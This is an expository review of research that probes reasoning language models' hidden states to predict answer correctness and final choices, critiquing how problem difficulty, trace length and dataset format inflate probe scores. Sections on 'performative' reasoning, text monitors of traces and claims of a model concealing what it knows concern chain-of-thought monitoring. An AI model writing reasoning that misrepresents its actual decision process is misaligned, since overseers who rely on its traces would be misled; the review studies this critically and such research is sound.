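Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether the most common of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, would be right. The model has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and the predictions got worse as it reasoned for longer.

| Reasoning effort | Answers right | Linear probe, AUROC | Small network, AUROC | Question's words (TF-IDF), AUROC |
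|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

One possible explanation is that with a longer trace, the outcome can depend more on what happens during the reasoning, which no state read beforehand could contain. Lugoloobi and colleagues prefer the explanation that the information is still there but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, because a small network recovered some of the loss at high effort. But the network's scores fall and then rise again, and all of these figures are based on few failures, since only 8 or 9 percent of answers were wrong at the higher settings.

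### "Solvable" and "unsolvable" questions

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, report a far stronger result from the same moment, before the model starts to reason. Linear classifiers separated questions that a reasoning model would solve from those it wouldn't with 97 to 99 percent accuracy. The group tested four models, including GPT-OSS-20B. It is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who probed intermediate answers.

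Zhang, Fu and colleagues gave each model about 30 problems from each of four mathematics competitions: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 2023 AMC and the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. The model answered each problem once, at temperature zero. They labelled a problem "solvable" for that model if the answer was right and "unsolvable" if it was wrong. They then pooled the competitions, balanced the two classes, and randomly split the problems into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.

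A fifth of 120 problems is 24, so one mistake lowers accuracy by about 4 points. A figure such as 98.9 percent therefore can't come from a single split of these problems. The result is also hard to reconcile with Lugoloobi and colleagues' AUROCs for GPT-OSS-20B, which reached at most 0.79. The problems and targets differ, but those differences don't obviously explain so large a gap.

As controls, Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested a classifier that knew only which competition a problem came from, which reached 63 to 67 percent accuracy, and one that used the text's length, format and density of notation, which reached 56 to 72 percent. These controls rule out the simplest explanations but not difficulty, because none of those features measures how hard the mathematics is. When the researchers trained and tested within one benchmark, accuracy was 89 to 96 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection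 of expert-level questions, and 70 to 89 percent on GSM8K. They attribute the larger drop on GSM8K to its having few unsolved problems to learn from. The drop would also make sense if the classifier relied on differences in difficulty, since GSM8K problems vary less in difficulty.

Among the questions the models solved, those near the classifier's boundary took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those further away. This is further evidence that the score behaves like a measure of difficulty, and the paper acknowledges that it may partly be one.

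An operator deciding whether a question is worth attempting, or which model should get it, needs a good estimate of how difficult the question is for this model. The same kind of signal is misleading when someone reads it slightly later, once the trace has begun, and takes it as evidence about how this particular attempt is going.

### After four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, read hidden states after 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 512 tokens of reasoning. David mainly used the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The problems came from MATH, with 750 from the two easiest of its five difficulty levels and 750 from the two hardest. At each point David pooled the last-layer states of the most recent four tokens, compressed them to at most 128 numbers and fitted a linear probe.

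The AUROC was already 0.84 after four tokens and stayed around 0.8 past the hundredth token. Together, the entropy of the next-token distribution and the length of the prefix reached an AUROC of at most 0.59 after eight tokens. David concludes that models assess their own chances of success almost as soon as they begin.

But four tokens is only about enough for "Okay, so I need", so almost all the information a probe can get from the hidden state at that point comes from the question. Difficulty is also unusually informative here because David used only easy and hard problems, leaving out the middle level. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. At those rates, a predictor given only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.77.

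David also scored the probe within each group, where it reached 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. The probe therefore detects more than which group a problem is in, but it may still be detecting difficulty rather than anything about the attempt, because problems within a group differ in difficulty and each problem had only one trace.

David also stopped every trace at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 were still running at that point. Many of the traces marked wrong may therefore have been cut off before the model could give its answer. If so, the probe was partly predicting which problems need more than 512 tokens, something the question indicates quite well.

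### After the first step

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) prompted nine models to solve MATH problems in numbered steps. They trained linear probes to predict errors, mostly from the last token of the finished solution. Eight of the models were ordinary chat models, and the ninth was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model.

The paper's headline AUROC of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B, using a probe that reads the complete solution. On 200 held-out problems, the other models with reported scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, and the distilled reasoning model scored highest among them. Some of the highest scores come from cross-validation on only 100 problems, including 0.977 for the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B. That model solved only 33 percent of the problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model solved 53 percent. The 512-token limit on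 solutions may explain the larger model's lower success rate. If it often reached the limit, its failures would also be easy to detect, because the last hidden state of a cut-off solution is very different from that of a solution that has just given its answer.

For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read only the end of the first step reached an AUROC of 0.787. Yuan and colleagues describe this as 98 percent of full-trace performance, comparing it with the 0.800 that the probe reached from the last token on a set of 89 traces. The first-step score is much further below the 0.95 that the same model's probe reached on 200 problems. With only 89 traces, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first-step score is also wide, from 0.634 to 0.840. For the distilled reasoning model, the first-step score was 0.686.

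Yuan and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on the words of the first step to test whether the signal was visible in the text. It scored 0.590, and they take the gap of 0.197 as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. They also asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Its average rating was 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the hidden state at the end of the first step reflects the whole problem as well as the step, while the text classifier was given only the step. If difficulty is what predicts failure, the classifier was missing the most useful part of the input. Counting words is also a weak way to judge mathematics (Subhnil and colleagues use a text baseline too, for the harder task of finding where a solution fails). A fairer test would give a capable text model both the problem and the first step. Without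 that test, the gap shows only that the hidden state is more informative than a word count of one step, which is far from enough to show concealment.

Yuan and colleagues give an example that difficulty doesn't explain well. A farmer has 52 cows, each giving 5 litres of milk a day, and the model had to work out the total for a week. It calculated 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The problem is easy and the model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, but the probe put the chance of an error at 93 percent. If cases like this were common, the probe would have to be detecting something about the attempt itself, but one example can't show how common they are.

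### How a probe can score well by recognising the problem

Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard one. A probe that gives every attempt at the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1 has learned nothing that distinguishes one attempt from another at the same problem.

Ten right traces and ten wrong ones make 100 pairs of one right and one wrong trace. In 81 pairs, the right trace is from the easy problem and the wrong trace is from the hard one, so the right trace scores higher. In 18 pairs, both traces are from the same problem and tie. Each tie counts as half, so these pairs add 9. In the remaining pair, the right trace is from the hard problem and the wrong trace is from the easy one, so the right trace scores lower. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either problem, every pair is a tie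 and the AUROC is 0.50.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this in a general form:

AUROC (all pairs) = λ · AUROC (same problem) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (different problems)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both traces come from the same problem, which is 0.18 in the example. The AUROC across different problems is 81/82, or 0.988, and 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 gives 0.90 again.

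Most of the experiments above use one trace per problem, which makes λ zero in the formula, so the AUROC consists entirely of comparisons between different problems. No AUROC, however high, can then show that the probe detects anything specific to the attempt. This applies to the experiments of David, of Afzal, of Zhang, Fu and colleagues, and of Yuan and colleagues in their main results. At temperature zero, there are no different attempts at a problem to tell apart.

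Difficulty alone can also predict correctness at the levels reported for probes. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems and predicted whether each was right from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. For 92 percent of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This method had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace or the question. It reached 0.917 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts per question by Llama-3.3-70B.

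### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The direct way to control for difficulty is to have the model attempt each problem several times and compare its right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues did this with 50 problems and five attempts at each, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Only problems with both right and wrong attempts allow this comparison, and each model had between 13 and 24 of them.

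They report the difference between wrong and right traces as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The table adds a rough conversion to AUROC, which assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The last column gives the AUROC of the same model's probe across different problems.

| Model | Problems with mixed results | Average error score, right traces | Average error score, wrong traces | d | Approximate AUROC | AUROC across problems |
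|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.76 (cross-validated) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | not given | not given | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

The paper's text reports significant differences, with d ranging from 0.55 to 0.83. But its table contains no 0.83, and the range leaves out the 14-billion-parameter model, whose effect is close to zero. The other three chat models show a moderate difference between right and wrong attempts, so their probes do seem to detect something beyond difficulty. This effect is much weaker than the headline results, and the probe that reached 0.96 across problems drops to about 0.65.

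The most relevant result here, for the distilled reasoning model, is null. Wrong traces scored slightly lower for error than right ones (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues explain that the model's high accuracy left too few problems with mixed results, only 14. Yet they count the Qwen2.5-7B result as support, though it comes from only 13 such problems. If 14 is too few to count against the signal, the Qwen2.5-7B result shouldn't count as support either.

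The comparison is also limited because, as Bulut points out, it used the probes that read complete solutions. By then a wrong solution contains its mistake. Yuan and colleagues never ran the comparison on first-step states, so the weak text classifier is the only control for difficulty behind their claim that the model's first-step states predict whether it will succeed.

Bulut ran the missing test at the very start of the trace and with many more attempts, using 256 by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. Following David's recipe, Bulut trained a probe on the states after four tokens and got an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then used the same probe to rank attempts within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.496 (95 percent confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near 0.5 at all ten points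 Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens.

This is the strongest evidence in the literature that the earliest signals reflect the problem. The 22 problems contain 94 percent of all the failures in the data, so they aren't an unrepresentative subset. The result has technical weaknesses, though. Bulut recomputed the hidden states with a compressed version of the model, whose most likely next token matched the recorded text about 91 percent of the time. The reconstruction also matches David's result only at the start. In Bulut's data the AUROC across problems fell to 0.678 after eight tokens and 0.586 after sixteen, while David's stayed near 0.8 for over a hundred. Bulut suggests that information about the problem fades from the latest states as the model writes. The two experiments used different models, and David's short length limit may have made outcomes easier to predict, but no one has tested whether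 either difference caused the discrepancy.

A probe trained across problems might also miss a signal that separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Bulut subtracted each problem's average state, which removes most of what identifies the problem, and trained a new probe on what was left. This probe was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. So the states contain some information about the attempt from quite early on, but very little on average.

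The early signal is also uneven across problems. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, three of the probes reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after only four tokens. On two of those three problems, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes skipped the reasoning and answered straight away, which was detectable from its first few tokens. The third problem showed no such difference in length, so something else about the opening distinguished its failures. But the model rarely got any of these three problems wrong, and together they account for only 84 of 2,178 failures. On the problems it failed often, nothing in the first tokens separated failures from successes.

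Bulut also tested whether early signals improved a prediction based only on the question. For two small models, the question's features, including MATH's own difficulty level, gave an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measures from the first 512 tokens, such as entropy and the movement of the hidden state, raised it to 0.85. The test set had only 33 traces, and the interval for the improvement runs from −0.054 to +0.167. The true benefit could be zero or quite large, so this experiment adds little to the comparison within problems.

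All of this concerns the start of the trace. Bulut predicts that the same controls would also substantially reduce the scores of probes that judge intermediate answers, but did not test it. The reduction might be smaller there, because an intermediate answer gives the probe something specific to judge, and because a single trace can contain both right and wrong ones, so the problem's difficulty can't fully determine the label.

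### Length, position and the format of the task

Difficulty also affects which traces are left to test. In David's data, the AUROC declined as the prefix got longer. David attributes this to selection rather than to the model becoming less confident. Easy problems finish early and drop out, so by 256 tokens the remaining traces come mainly from hard problems and are mostly wrong. Within the easy group and within the hard group, the probe's accuracy hardly changed with prefix length.

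David takes this stability as a sign that the model keeps assessing itself throughout, but it fits at least as well with the rival account that the probe recognises difficulty. Such a probe will do well while easy and hard problems are mixed together, lose its advantage when only hard ones are left, and stay level within a group. Under either account, AUROC at different positions is measured on different sets of problems unless the experimenter keeps the set fixed. Bulut could keep it fixed up to the 128th token because no trace in that data ended sooner.

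Hidden states also carry information about how far along the trace is. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided traces from three reasoning models into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from, given only that token's hidden state. Accuracy was 27 to 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The best probe, for Qwen3-4B, was off by about one part on average. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which were excluded from training, accuracy fell to between 13 and 25 percent.

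They caution that the probes may be detecting the token's position and the expected length of the trace rather than progress towards a solution. This would complicate predicting correctness, because long traces tend to come from hard problems and to be wrong more often. Suppose two traces have both reached token 2,000. If one state looks 90 percent finished and the other 10 percent, the first trace will probably end at about 2,200 tokens and the second at about 20,000. A probe could therefore correctly rank the first trace above the second without any information about the quality of either. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty but not that of length, since those attempts can differ greatly in length, as they do in two of Bulut's three exceptional problems.

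A probe can also respond to the format of the task. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, though their probe predicted the kind of reasoning rather than correctness. They gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions from three datasets, one meant to test deduction, one induction and one abduction (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe on the last input token identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. They then removed from the hidden states everything a linear model could predict from the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, which is chance for three classes.

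The paper's title claims somewhat more than this experiment shows. Each kind of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so the labels for reasoning type and dataset matched exactly, and removing one was bound to remove the other. The hidden states might still distinguish deduction from induction, but a perfect score in this design is no evidence that they do.

Pooling datasets can mislead researchers about correctness probes in the same way, though less severely. If a model solves 90 percent of the problems in one dataset and 30 percent in another of the same size, a probe that recognises only which dataset a problem came from will have an AUROC of 0.81. It helps to score each dataset separately, but not to keep the test problems separate from the training problems, because new problems from the same dataset share its format.

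## Reading which answer the model will give

A probe can predict that an answer will probably be wrong by detecting that the question is hard, but it can't use difficulty to predict whether the model will pick option A or option C. A probe that predicts the model's choice has to detect something more specific. Its training labels are the model's final answers, so it needs no answer key, but the answer it predicts may still be incorrect even if the model does choose it.

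### When commitment can stand in for correctness

A probe that usually predicts a model's eventual answer is correct roughly as often as the model. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, and a probe predicts its answer 90 percent of the time. Even if the probe's misses all fall on questions the model gets right, the probe's prediction is the correct answer on 80 percent of questions. If the model gets only half the questions right, the same probe's prediction is correct on between 40 and 60 percent of them.

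Predicting whether the answer will be right is harder than predicting which letter the model will give. If the probe is equally confident on right and wrong traces, its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness, however well it predicts the letter. Its confidence helps tell right traces from wrong ones only if the model settles on an answer later, or less firmly, on questions it gets wrong.

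### Three readers of the same prefix

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace. They used the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B. The questions, all with four options, came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA with 198 questions.

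The first method is a probe on the hidden states. The second is forced answering, which uses the probabilities that the model gives the four letters. The third, which Boppana and colleagues call the monitor, is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that is given only the text so far. They instruct it to infer which option the first model is leaning towards, without solving the question itself, and to return "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

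Their probe is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. In its simplest form it computes

aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

p = softmax(V Σₜ aₜhₜ + c)

Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t at one layer, and q is a learned vector used to score how useful each token is. The weights aₜ add up to 1. The matrix V and the vector c turn the weighted average into four scores, and softmax turns those into probabilities for answers A to D. If three tokens have usefulness scores of 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the third.

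Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on prefixes of random length, because a probe trained only on finished traces could learn to detect the sentence near the end that states the answer, which would make it useless earlier in the trace. They trained one probe per layer and reported the best layer.

For R1 on MMLU, the attention probe predicted the final letter with 88.0 percent accuracy, averaged over all positions in a trace and then over questions. A linear probe reading one token at a time got 31.9 percent, barely above chance. This is probably because the model doesn't have to store its answer in every token's hidden state. Its attention heads can look back at the tokens that hold the relevant information, and the current token's hidden state may only need to hold enough to predict a comma. Linear probes do much better at well-chosen positions, such as the end of a stretch of text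 that contains an answer, which is where Zhang and colleagues applied their probe.

An attention probe is more flexible than a linear one, so it might compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. The probe scored 28.2 percent on the usual control with random labels, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because even a probe that solved the questions couldn't predict random labels on new ones. Forced answering is better evidence that the hidden states contain the answer, because it uses the model itself to produce the answer, and it also recovered many answers early.

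### Measuring performative reasoning

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. In 215 of 522 R1 traces, the probe began with at least 90 percent confidence in one letter and never dropped below that. These traces also had fewer backtracks and sudden realisations per step. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved at similar rates, but R1's eventual letter was still partly predictable from the start. The probe, forced answering or both matched it on about 60 percent of questions, whereas at least one of two independent random guesses would match it on 44 percent.

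Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. To measure this, they fit a quadratic curve to each reader's accuracy over the trace. They then average the absolute difference between the slopes of the probe and monitor curves, |ΔProbe − ΔMonitor|, over steps of 5 percent of the trace.

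| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the datasets is very large for R1 but only about two to one for GPT-OSS, so "hard questions get genuine reasoning" describes R1 much better than GPT-OSS.

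The measure also captures how fast the monitor's accuracy catches up with the probe's, not how much the text leaves out, so it makes sense only alongside the accuracy curves. Suppose the probe is right 85 percent of the time throughout, while the monitor's accuracy rises steadily from 25 to 85 percent. With position running from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0 and 0.6, and the measure is 0.6. If the monitor instead stayed at 25 percent to the end, the text would reveal even less, but both slopes and the measure would be 0.

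The monitor's rules also widen the early gap. The monitor can abstain and isn't allowed to solve the question itself, while the probe and forced answering always give a letter. This is a fair test of what the trace reveals about the answer the model is leaning towards, but it doesn't test whether the hidden states contain anything a reader couldn't work out from the question. R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so another strong model could predict most of R1's answers just by answering the questions.

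### Model size, calibration and a harder test

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models distilled from R1. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the trace, rose with model size, from 55.4 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5 percent at 7 billion, 71.8 percent at 14 billion and 73.4 percent at 32 billion, compared with 88.0 percent for R1. In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The gap between the probe and the monitor was also narrower in the smaller models, especially early in the trace.

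Larger models recall more facts without working them out, which would explain why probes can read their answers sooner. But part of the trend may come from the probes themselves. At most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes failed to learn the answer, and Boppana and colleagues suspect a training problem. The probes for the 32-billion-parameter model were also unstable.

For R1, the probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy on both datasets. For GPT-OSS, it was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy here means predicting the letter the model will choose, not the correct letter, although on MMLU the two are close. When Boppana and colleagues stopped traces once the probe reached 95 percent confidence, the letters it predicted were correct 97 percent as often as R1's own answers.

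Probes trained only on MMLU predicted GPQA answers with 67.8 percent accuracy for R1 and 50.7 percent for GPT-OSS. Some of the drop from MMLU must come from the questions, since answers that take longer to work out are harder to predict early. Training the probes further on 19 GPQA questions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but this doesn't show how much a probe fitted to GPQA would gain, because the extra training could hardly have changed the probes. It used a learning rate of 0.00001, and at that rate R1's probes had stayed at chance on MMLU even after 20 passes through the full training data.

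### Decisions readable before the trace begins, and decisions that aren't

Other experiments also find that how well an answer can be predicted at the outset depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports results from linear probes applied to five chat models just before they began to reason. The probes predicted each model's eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99 or higher when the task was spotting anachronisms, and between 0.69 and 0.88 when it was logical deduction. Logical deduction was also the task on which writing out their reasoning helped the models most, as one would expect if they worked out the answer while writing.

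Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a reasoning model will call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped about 5 percent of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

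The request and the list of tools may explain much of the early success. One benchmark combines requests that no available tool fits with simple requests that a tool can handle. A probe could do well there by recognising whether any tool matched the request, whether or not the model had decided anything.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, controlled for this and got a very different result. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides at certain points whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13 percent of these points. They trained linear probes to predict the model's decision and compared them with a classifier given only the words of the conversation. To stop the probes from relying on differences between kinds of conversation, they compared decisions within one kind at a time.

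| Where the classifier reads | AUROC for the model's decision |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Hidden state before reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For the first three quarters of the trace, the hidden states predicted the decision no better than the conversation's wording did. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, a linear probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, against 0.621 for the wording alone. A probe at that position can therefore detect a decision when there is one, so its failure in the reasoning model is decent evidence that the model hadn't yet decided.

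It is less certain when in the trace the model decides. Mendi and Bent probed single tokens, and Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes missed answers that an attention probe could read. This limitation may also explain the dip in the tool-calling experiment. An attention probe on the Why2Speak traces might detect the decision before the end. The late jump could also be less impressive than it looks, because by then the model may have written its decision in plain words, and the text classifier was not given the reasoning. The experiment has only 196 examples, and it used shortened conversations. On complete conversations, Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal before the reasoning began.

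Why2Speak also shows how often a model can commit to a wrong decision. On a test of 400 moments, the reasoning model stayed silent at 58 percent of those where it should have spoken, and spoke at 23 percent of those where it should have stayed silent. Even a nearly perfect reading of the model's decision at the end of the trace would therefore be a poor guide to the right decision.

### An available answer may not be a settled one

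A probe can find an answer in a model's hidden states that the model wouldn't give if asked. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) therefore objects to treating an early predictable answer as one the model has committed to. Dalton tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on addition problems with four- and six-digit numbers, and forced an answer after each step of the written working.

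Among traces that ended correctly, the models could often give the right sum before any working. Accuracy then fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Dalton warns against reading this as the model forgetting the answer, because a partial result may become the most likely continuation when the text breaks off just after "write down 0, carry over 1". Forced answering has this weakness in reasoning models too. Its accuracy also fell in the second half of the trace in Boppana and colleagues' distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

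Dalton counted an answer as committed only once it was correct and stayed correct at every later check. Halfway through the working, at most 18.8 percent of traces met this standard for any combination of model and problem length. By the end, between 40.0 and 84.4 percent did. Traces where the model settled firmly on a wrong sum are included in the total but never count as committed. This lowers all the percentages, but it doesn't explain why so much of the rise comes late.

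In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every sentence, force an answer, and record the probability of the answer's first token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this probability most, whether or not the answer is correct. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on an answer in one jump. After the boundary, the probability stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with the full trace.

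The boundary's position varied greatly between models. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 percent. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues conclude the opposite. They may disagree partly because they studied different traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning. The remaining questions vary less in difficulty, so its effect is harder to detect.

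Some readings detect the answer's wording instead of the solution. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to convert hidden states from earlier layers into next-token probabilities. In one example, the model has to find the smallest value of (a+b+c+d)(1/a+1/b+1/c+1/d). When it writes a line showing by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that the product is at least 16, the answer's probability under the lens is 0.00. On the next line, the model writes that the minimum is therefore 16, and the probability is 1.00. A late reading can therefore miss a solution the model has already written out, just as an early reading can detect an answer the model later drops.

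### Does the later text do any work?

Boppana and colleagues show that a probe or a forced answer can often recover the final choice before the text reveals it. This does not establish that the later text is for show, as the word "performative" suggests, because that text might still check the choice and occasionally overturn it. In one of their examples, R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 prints. The probe's confidence in option B rose to 90 percent while R1 went through the options using the rules of Python 2. R1 then corrected the version error and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

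When a calibrated probe predicts an answer with 90 percent confidence, the model gives a different answer about one time in ten. In some of these traces the probe misread the model's state, and in the others the model later switched answers. An operator can't tell in advance which traces these are, so checking can be worthwhile even if it leaves most answers unchanged.

Changing the text tests its influence more directly. Scalena and colleagues shifted a share of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the 2025 AIME by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition they altered only the text after the commitment boundary, and in the other they cut the trace off at the boundary and altered the text before it.

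| Numbers altered | Same answer, text after the boundary altered | Same answer, text before the boundary altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 95% | 61% |
| 50 percent | 72% | 27% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, though the comparison somewhat favours that result, because altering the later text leaves a clean copy of the earlier working, while altering the earlier text leaves no clean copy of anything. The model doesn't ignore the later text, since altering half the numbers in it changed 28 percent of answers. Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it, but they caution that it may have uses a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

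Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked when a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. They took solutions with correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With the chat model Gemma-2-9B, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9 percent of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5 to 74.8 to 57.9 percent. Human annotators found that the automatic labels overstated the figure for BIG-Bench Hard, but the order stayed the same after their corrections.

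The kind of error doesn't explain the pattern, because the same kind, altered numbers, led to wrong answers in 64.5 percent of continuations on a hard arithmetic task and 3.9 percent on GSM8K. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that written reasoning matters more on harder questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one reasoning model in the study, was misled much less often, at rates of 5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 percent on the same three datasets.

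But a low rate doesn't show that the original step was useless, because the model may have recovered by recomputing the step from the correct ones before it or by noticing the mistake.

Text might help a model even when its wording makes no difference, because each extra token adds computation by requiring another pass through all the layers. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that experiments should separate what the text says, how the hidden states develop, and how much computation the model gets.

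Mendi and Bent ran a test that separates the first of these from the last. When they replaced the model's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3 percent of its decisions changed. When they cut the reasoning off halfway and kept the first half, 27.7 percent changed. So the content of the first half helped determine some decisions, even though their probes at the halfway point predicted the decision no better than predictions based on the conversation's wording.

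## Uncertainty in the model's next-token and answer distributions

The probes described so far all needed labelled traces and access to hidden states. Several groups instead use the spread of the model's next-token probabilities to predict correctness without training anything. Others sample a few answers from an unfinished trace and measure how much the answers disagree. Both methods measure uncertainty, so both can fail when a model is sure of a wrong answer.

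### Token entropy, and the tokens that carry it

Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.69 nats). If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.24 bits.

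A small share of tokens accounts for most of the entropy in a trace. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted 45.9 million tokens from three R1-Distill-Qwen models by entropy. The lowest 60 percent contributed almost nothing to the total, and the highest 20 percent were mainly transition words such as "wait" and "but". The word count left out numbers, symbols and word fragments, so it can't show how much entropy those carry. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar words in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's high-entropy stretches, where "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check" were among the most common.

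A trace's average entropy therefore roughly counts how often the model hesitates or changes direction, but it also depends on the form of the text. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models were more certain about digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than about ordinary words, and more certain about the later pieces of a word than about its first piece. So two equally sound traces can differ in average entropy because one contains more formulas.

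High entropy late in a trace may come after the model has found its answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues cut traces at high-entropy points and made the model answer from what remained. Dropping the last segment removed 26.8 percent of the tokens but lowered accuracy only from 92.8 to 92.6 percent. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the literature and finds no consensus on what entropy in a trace captures.

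### Entropy in right and wrong responses

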